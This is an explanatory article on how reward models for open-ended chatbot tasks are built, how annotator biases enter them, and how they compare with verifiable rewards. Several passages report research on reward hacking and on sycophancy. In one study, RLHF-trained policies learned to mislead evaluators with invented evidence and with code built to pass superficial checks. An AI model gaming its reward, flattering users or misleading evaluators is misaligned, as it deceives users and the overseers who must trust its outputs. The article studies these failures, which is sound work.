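# Reward models for open-ended tasks: how they are built, how they fail, and how they compare with verifiable rewards

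## What a reward model does and why open-ended tasks use one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and an answer to it and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To build a reward model, people pick the answer they prefer from each of many thousands of pairs. The model learns from these choices, rather than from a written scoring rule, to predict what people would pick in new cases. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for human preference.

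Developers use reward models late in the making of a chatbot. They first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet helpful. In the second stage, called post-training, they adjust the model to give good answers. One of the main tools for this is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward.

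### The training loop

The language model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer, which is then scored. An algorithm slightly changes the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with another prompt. In the basic version, the whole answer receives a single score once it is complete, even if it is five paragraphs long.

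The scorer is the difficult part. Suppose the prompt is "A shop sells four pens for £3. What do twenty pens cost?" A programmer can write a few lines of code that find the last number in the answer and return 1 if it is 15 and 0 otherwise. A fixed rule or program like this is called a verifier. For a programming problem, the verifier might run the submitted code against a set of tests. The score depends only on what the verifier checks, and the same answer always gets the same score.

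Now suppose the prompt is "I've been in my job for six years and I'm bored, but my partner is out of work. Should I resign?" One good answer might advise finding another job before giving notice, another might start with how many months the couple's savings would last, and a third might question whether the job is causing the boredom. A request like this, with many acceptable answers and no reference answer that settles correctness, is an open-ended task. A programmer could write rules for checking the answers, such as requiring them to stay under 300 words and mention notice periods, but an answer could pass every rule and be terrible advice.

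People can often tell good advice from bad even when they could not write a rule for judging it or an ideal answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) rejected having people score everything during training, because reinforcement learning needs too many trials for this to be practical. One set of language-model experiments from 2024 used 300,000 scored answers per training run, which would take people 5,000 hours to read at a minute each. The 2017 paper instead proposed that people judge a small sample of behaviour, and that a model learn to predict their judgements and supply the reward for everything else.

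A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer an annotator preferred. The model usually starts as a language model. The developer replaces its last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number, and then trains it until the preferred answer in each comparison tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. A model that outputs only the number is a scalar reward model. Zhong and colleagues also describe generative reward models, which give their judgement as text and can write out their reasoning first.

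Training a policy on a reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training it on a verifier's results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Origins

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each choice. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) built on earlier experiments with text, applying the approach to summaries of Reddit posts and releasing nearly 65,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of a small model trained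 this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything an OpenAI customer might type. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024), a report on post-training open models, introduced the name RLVR for the RLHF procedure with a verification function in place of the reward model. Others had already done this for mathematics alone, but *Tulu 3* made it one stage in the training of a general assistant.

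### The two objectives

The resemblance between the two procedures is plainest in the mathematics. In a shortened form of the notation that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, use for both, RLHF adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(\theta)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[K(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection, and $y$ is an answer. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the variables in its subscript, which are prompts from the collection and answers sampled from the policy. The reward model's score is $r_\phi(x,y)$, and its parameters $\phi$ stay fixed while the policy is trained. Without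 the second term, the objective would be to maximize the average score.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, which is normally a copy of the model as it stood when this stage began. $K(x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single prompt it is

$$K(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

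and it equals zero when the two policies agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Suppose training has made some answer a thousand times more probable than it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with $\beta = 0.05$, the highest value that Lambert and colleagues tried with a reward model, that answer loses about 0.35 from its score.

The objective's exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At $\beta = 0.05$, a difference of 0.35 between two answers' scores shifts the odds between them by a factor of about a thousand. Real training runs stop well short of this solution, but small errors in the reward model can still cause large changes in what the policy writes.

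Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, when they might otherwise collapse into a single kind, and it keeps them similar to the answers the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies only to learned scorers. A reward model is trained on comparisons of particular answers, so its scores are unreliable for very different ones. Some of those scores will be too high, and training the policy to get high scores tends to steer it towards the overrated answers.

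This is called reward hacking, where the reward goes up without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. If annotators often preferred the longer of two pieces of career advice because it contained more information, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy can then earn a higher reward by padding its answers. Similarly, the policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length accounted for about a third of their larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart. Most of the gain remained after correcting for length, and annotators still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Christiano and colleagues had also encountered reward hacking, and found that gathering new comparisons as the policy changed kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and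 colleagues added the KL penalty to counter over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer.

For RLVR, Lambert and colleagues change one symbol:

$$J_{\mathrm{RLVR}}(\theta)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[K(x)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

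The function $v$ is the verifier, and $\alpha$ is the reward for a correct answer, which *Tulu 3* sets at 10 and Yin and colleagues set at 1. Since the reward is either $\alpha$ or zero, its average is $\alpha$ times the probability that the policy answers correctly. Apart from the penalty, RLVR therefore maximises the share of training prompts that the policy gets right, as judged by the verifier. RLHF maximises a reward model's estimate of what annotators would like, which is considerably further from what people actually want.

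The two methods differ in which prompts they can work on, not in their use of the penalty. Lambert and colleagues kept the penalty for RLVR, while Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in all their runs, including those with a reward model. *Tulu 3* has 29,946 verifiable prompts. Half are mathematics problems with known answers, and half are instructions that carry a checkable constraint. The second half shows that a single request can be partly checkable and partly open-ended. If a user asks for a story under a certain length, a program can check the length but cannot judge whether the story is good.

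A developer can also use comparisons without building a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons, using a formula derived from the RLHF objective, so that the policy acts as its own implicit reward model. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for the preference stage of *Tulu 3*. In their trial, reinforcement learning against a reward model scored about the same as DPO or slightly worse, and took roughly 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They had not tried to tune the reward model, so the trial is stronger evidence about computing time than about which method gives better results.

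### How much of real use is open-ended

Reward models matter because people use chatbots much more for open-ended tasks, such as writing and advice, than for tasks that a verifier can easily check. The best public evidence for this is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic, without any person reading them. In July 2025, writing made up 24% of use, down from 36% a year earlier, and practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and generating ideas, made up about 29%. Writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages. Computer programming and mathematical calculation, which suit verifiers best, made up 4.2% and 3% of messages over the whole sample.

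These topics are only a rough guide to what a rule can check. Tutoring accounts for about a tenth of all messages, and some of it must involve exercises with definite answers. About two thirds of writing requests are for changes to text the user supplies, such as a translation or a summary. These have no single correct version, but they are more constrained than a poem. The figures are also more than a year old, and the sample leaves out users on business plans and software that calls the models directly. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that much programming has moved there, and they cite a separate study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which put programming at 33% of work-related conversations.

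An earlier and quite different sample shows a similar pattern. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers for the 2022 work, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, and classification and question answering about 18%. One example the researchers wrote to illustrate these prompts is a request for five ideas "for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Verifiers alone would leave most of these prompts without a reward, so reinforcement learning on creative writing and subjective questions still relies on reward models, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) observe in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*.

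A reward model can score a response to any prompt, but the score may be wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose choices were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. Some of that shortfall reflects human disagreement, since the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A rule that looks for the number 15 also makes mistakes, but they are narrower in kind and, on prompts that suit the rule, fewer. Developers often use verifiers where an answer is checkable and a reward model everywhere else. It is still unclear how far a policy can train on a fallible imitation of human judgement before its answers stop getting better and only its scores improve.

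## Collecting comparisons, and the biases annotators bring

A reward model learns to predict what its annotators chose, whatever their reasons were. More labels will average out random mistakes, such as accidental clicks, but they won't remove annotator bias, which is a systematic tendency to prefer something other than quality. If most annotators trust a confident tone, for example, more labels will only strengthen the reward model's bias toward it. Developers can introduce annotator bias at any stage of the collection.

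### From prompt to label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a dataset of comparisons as the result of three successive draws:

$$P(x, y_A, y_B, c)\;=\;P(x)\;\cdot\;P(y_A, y_B\mid x)\;\cdot\;P(c\mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the answers, and $c$ is the label. To find out what drives the label, the researchers analysed seven public datasets, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. They used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to reduce the differences between paired answers to a few recurring features, and a language model to describe each feature, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. About four features per pair were enough to recover 67% of a full reward model's advantage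 over guessing. These are correlations, so a feature may only accompany whatever influenced the annotators, but a reward model can still learn it.

Prompts can come from a product's customers, as InstructGPT's did, from visitors to a public website, or from annotators hired to hold conversations on set themes. The source matters because a reward model applies what it learned from one set of prompts to others. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the labels might still penalise mentions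 of sustainability in a conversation about insulating a house, where the subject is relevant.

Annotators can reveal preferences only about the ways in which the answers differ. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, sampled answers independently from 21 language models at high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction as PRISM but had a single model write four answers with diverse values. In PRISM, the answers to a question about abortion differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages at all. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the substance varies. For instance, one answer suggests practical steps and another suggests a change of mindset. Because this analysis needs only the answers, developers can run it before they pay for labels.

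Instructions also tell annotators whose point of view to take. Anthropic asked the crowd workers for its HH-RLHF dataset to pick the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena) type their own prompts and vote for whichever of two models' answers they like better. More specific instructions only partly help. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators to mark ten separate types of error, and mixed in answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt, apparently because they had already decided the answers were bad.

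Finally, the annotator records a judgement, most simply by choosing between two answers. This choice leaves out how much better the winner was, so a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one can lose in the same way. Developers can instead ask for a graded preference or a separate rating of each answer. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators two answers together but collected a rating from 1 to 5 for each, because earlier work had found the best agreement with that arrangement. A choice among four answers, as in Community Alignment, yields three comparisons of the winner with a loser. All three depend on a single judgement, so a lapse of attention affects them all.

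### Four kinds of annotator

Crowd workers are plentiful and can label prompts on almost any everyday subject. They are also mostly attentive. Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers with perfect approval records on the recruitment site Prolific, and these workers rated the mismatched answer below the answer it was paired with more than 97% of the time. Crowd workers are less reliable when a judgment takes effort. They can see at a glance whether an answer is fluent, but checking a fact means leaving the page, and a worker with no personal stake in the answer has little reason to do so.

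Experts can catch mistakes that crowd workers miss, provided they have enough time to check each answer, and a developer needs them wherever the quality of an answer depends on specialist knowledge. They cost more, so there are usually fewer of them, and each expert's tastes have more influence on the data. They may also share the conventions of their profession. Doctors, for example, may prefer an answer that a colleague would admire to one that a frightened patient could follow.

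People who use the product bring real requests and know best what they wanted, but they may want things that the developer does not want to train into the model. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, and engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 most affected Arena comparisons and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, was 46.2%, compared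 with 8.9% without the reversal and 25% for random guessing. Its performance on the rest of the test did not decline.

A language model can also supply the labels, at a small fraction of the cost. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list two biases in such labels: models tend to favour their own output, and their verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether news articles supported the summaries written from them. Two of the strongest gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Yet the models in the test matched the human label on only about 70 to 74% of summaries. Two models with that accuracy and agreement must both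 differ from the human label on at least a fifth of the summaries, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. Some of those human labels are surely wrong, but agreement between AI annotators is still poor evidence that either is right.

Developers usually give an AI annotator written criteria, and the wording can create a bias of its own. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) searched some 3,600 values drawn from real conversations with AI systems for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They found pleasant-sounding ones such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one small language model on criteria that emphasised it and another on criteria that played it down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasising criteria agreed inappropriately with the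 user about 3 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The study used a single small model and values selected as likely to cause the problem, so it shows that criteria can create this bias but not how often they do.

### Confident wording

The clearest early evidence that style can hide errors comes from the second half of Hosking and colleagues' experiment. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and collected 1,500 answers, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. Because the hidden instructions might have changed the true number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

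Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Across the set, assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone is weak evidence of bias, since good answers may simply sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own labels does point to a bias, although the researchers knew their hypothesis and describe their labels as not strictly unbiased.

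Factual errors also counted for little in the overall score. In an earlier part of the work, the researchers used 900 answers to estimate how much each type of error lowered the ratings given by a separate group. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to score a confident falsehood higher than an honest refusal.

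Later work suggests that annotators' preference for confident answers depends on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and that giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where many prompts concern religion or politics, asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8 points. Declining to express any opinion on a controversial topic also lowered it there, by 14 points, so PRISM's annotators seem to have wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking sides.

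### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether comparisons reward it. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model of the form

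$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)\;=\;\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} w_i f_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if there is no difference. The weight $w_i$ measures how much the feature counts, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. This simple model predicted unseen choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

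No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. Training pressure towards flattery therefore competes with pressure towards honesty. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to select answers or to train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Even so, the answers that scored highest among many samples were less truthful than those that scored highest when the reward model was given a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

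This analysis is limited because agreeing with a user who is right is good service. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question using a language model as a grader. It first assesses whether the user's claim is valid, then rates the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied it to nearly 42,000 examples from three datasets. In the table below, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

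| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

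The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless. In HH-RLHF the gap is 14.5 points when the user has made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when the user is wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when the user should have met some resistance. These gaps are raw differences, whereas Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

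One plausible reason for the Arena result is that its voters judge answers to their own questions. People seem to be more susceptible to flattery when they are its object. The best evidence for this is a *Science* article, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than humans. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

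The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either validated or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns. In all three, validation made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet participants rated the validating replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In two of the experiments, one that compared warm with neutral wording and one that used live chat, validated participants were also 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these are differences between groups, not choices between replies. No reply was neutral about the participant's conduct, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. Still,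 the feedback buttons in products collect the same kind of rating, from a single user who has seen a single answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then had to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback in training. Users give a thumbs-up, for example, right after reading a response and before acting on its advice, so a model that earns more of them may only have become more pleasant to read. The Decoder also reports that, according to Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, developers deliberately used RLHF to make a model more flattering after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

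### Convincing wrong answers

Annotators who try hard to be accurate can still approve a wrong answer if it is persuasive enough, and RLHF can make answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks where the truth could be established independently. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about the passages, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

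For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. After RLHF, evaluators approved the policy's answers 9.4 percentage points more often with the Arena reward model and 6.0 points more often with the other, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the rate of mistaken approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Arena reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other. On the programming task, this rate rose by 18.3 points. The policy learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

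The second reward model for the reading task learned from evaluators who had no time limit, but the policy trained on it still became more misleading. Giving more time to the annotators who supply the training data may therefore not be enough to prevent this. The experiment does not show how well people with unlimited time would have judged the trained policy's arguments, because everyone who evaluated them had a deadline. The policies were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

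The programming test used no reward model. Wen and colleagues observed that their evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as closely as a second evaluator's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. The policy learned to write programs that passed a hurried check, and evaluators who checked that way then accepted them.

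The researchers could count the mistakes because both tasks have correct answers. There is no answer key for advice or criticism, so a similar decline there couldn't be detected this way.

### Familiar text

Annotators may also favour writing that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in cognitive psychology that people favour the familiar. They tested for the bias in preference datasets. Annotators tend to choose the answer to which a language model assigns a higher probability before post-training, even when both answers are equally correct. They argue that this bias plays a central part in mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving much the same answer to an open-ended request.

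The RLHF objective magnifies such a preference. Suppose that a reward consists of an answer's real quality, $q(x,y)$, plus a bonus for familiarity, $\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}\;\exp\!\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose two openings for a story are equally good, but one is twice as probable as the other under the reference policy. With $\beta=0.05$ and an illustrative $\gamma$ of 0.1, the exponent is 3, so the more familiar opening becomes eight times as probable as the other, even if neither annotators nor users think it is better. A larger dataset, or a reward model that fitted these annotators perfectly, would produce the same result.

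It is less certain how much of the sameness in chatbots' writing comes from annotators. *Verbalized Sampling* presents their bias as a fundamental cause, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that mode collapse is not inevitable, and that some models on some datasets are more varied than the text they should resemble. It also cites work in which some model families lost most of their variety while learning to imitate example answers. That stage uses no comparisons, so bias in annotators' comparisons cannot have caused that part of the loss.

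### Whose preferences the labels record

Preference datasets often reflect the views of a narrow group of people. The crowd workers in the study of assertiveness were native English speakers. The participants in the *Science* experiments lived in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues caution that people elsewhere may respond differently to flattery.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of the three datasets, the preference for agreeable answers almost disappeared in Community Alignment, which deliberately recruited annotators across five countries. This suggests that the choice of annotators might matter, and the researchers recommend more representative pools partly for this reason. But Community Alignment also used different prompts, and its four answers came from one model, while Arena's pairs usually came from two. Community Alignment's annotators may also have been thinking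 about values when they chose. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference, if any, is due to nationality.

Differences within a single dataset are easier to interpret because everyone worked under the same procedure. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs rather than bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, one of the strongest effects in the data. But when Movva and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each annotator, they found that about 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided annotators so sharply. They also found preferences that varied with country, gender and politics. A reward model that gives every user the majority's choice would give nearly a fifth of these annotators a layout they don't prefer, and it would override minority preferences on more important matters too.

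Switching to AI annotators does not remove bias, since they pick up the biases in the data their developers used. Language does not always have the expected effect, however. In Gehrmann's test of summaries, the models' accuracy was fairly similar across languages and lowest in English.

### Checks a collector can run

A developer can measure many of these biases on a small part of the data before training. The most informative check is to have experts re-label a sample, with as much time as they need and without seeing the original labels or knowing which model wrote each answer. Where the experts disagree with the original crowd workers matters more than how often they do. Disagreement that is equally common on assertive and cautious answers is probably noise, but if the crowd workers miss errors mainly in assertive answers, the developer has found a bias and can estimate its size. When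 researchers re-label data themselves, it helps to include at least one person who does not know the hypothesis.

Length needs separate treatment because longer answers often have more headings, detail and qualifications. Comparing only pairs of nearly equal length shows whether annotators still favour those features. Movva and colleagues instead kept all the pairs and adjusted for the difference in word count, which wastes less data but relies on a statistical model of how length affects annotators' choices.

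Developers can plant errors to test whether annotators are checking what they should. An answer to the wrong prompt will expose someone who isn't reading, but annotators who passed that test 97% of the time still missed many factual errors. A harder test changes one date or dosage in an otherwise sound answer, and words the answer confidently for some annotators and hesitantly for others. The difference in detection rates measures the effect of tone. Developers should repeat the test with answers from the policy as training proceeds, because annotators who catch errors in an early model's answers may miss them in a later model's. With AI annotators, developers can also swap the order of the two answers and see how often the verdict changes.

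None of this works well for personal advice, which may contain no fact to falsify. A collector can instead follow Cheng and colleagues and use disputes in which a large group of outsiders has already judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Annotators who regularly prefer the reply that takes that person's side are rewarding validation. The outsiders have their own norms, so it helps to get verdicts from more than one community.

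## Training the reward model on noisy and conflicting labels

Even a carefully collected dataset contains contradictory labels, because some annotators click the wrong answer, judge in a hurry, or want different things. Training has to turn these labels into one set of scores. Most reward models do this with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. How the formula handles disagreement determines which labeling errors do lasting damage and whose preferences the scores reflect.

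### The Bradley–Terry loss

The formula gives each answer a strength, $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and assumes that an answer wins in proportion to its share of the combined strength:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)\;=\;\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}\;=\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\;=\;\sigma(d),\qquad d=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

Here $A\succ B$ means that the annotator prefers A. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r(x,A)}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the score gap. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the annotator prefers A. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

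Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a comparison in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}\;=\;-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31. The difference between the two losses always equals the gap between the scores, so a wrong label raises the loss more when the model is more confident. At a gap of 5, a label that agrees with the model adds less than 0.01 to the loss, and one that disagrees adds 5.01. A few careless labels on easy pairs can therefore strongly influence training.

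The slope of the loss determines how hard each label pushes on the score gap. At a gap of 1, a label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27, and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. These forces balance when 73% of the labels favor A, so the gap then settles at 1. With enough labels for a pair, the fitted gap reproduces the observed split, whatever caused it.

If every label favours A, no finite score gap minimises the loss, because widening the gap always lowers it a little more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this in its analysis by adding a small penalty on large scores. In practice, most pairs have only one label, so nearly every pair is unanimous. The gaps still stay moderate, mainly because the same parameters have to fit many similar pairs with different outcomes and because developers stop training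 early.

Counting comparisons can also overstate the amount of evidence. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together solved the problem and took less computation.

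### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If a developer added 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt, the model's predictions would not change. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and collecting more comparisons does not determine that constant. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a contract summary that scores 1. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by annotators averaged zero, which fixes one constant for the whole dataset but does not make scores comparable across prompts.

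These constants do not affect the optimal policy. In the solution to the RLHF objective, a constant $b$ multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, $e^{b/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constants matter if a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only answers that score above 2 for a later round of training. This rule might discard excellent answers to one prompt and keep poor answers to another.

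The size of the gaps between scores affects the policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With $\beta=0.05$, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 55, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by about 7. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, would be the same for both.

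### Forms of output

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by what they output and how many answers they judge at once. A model may output a number, a written critique followed by a number, or only text that contains the verdict. It may be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, choosing between answers. The standard scalar reward model is pointwise and outputs only a number. It takes little compute to run and gives the same answer the same score every time, but it does not explain its scores.

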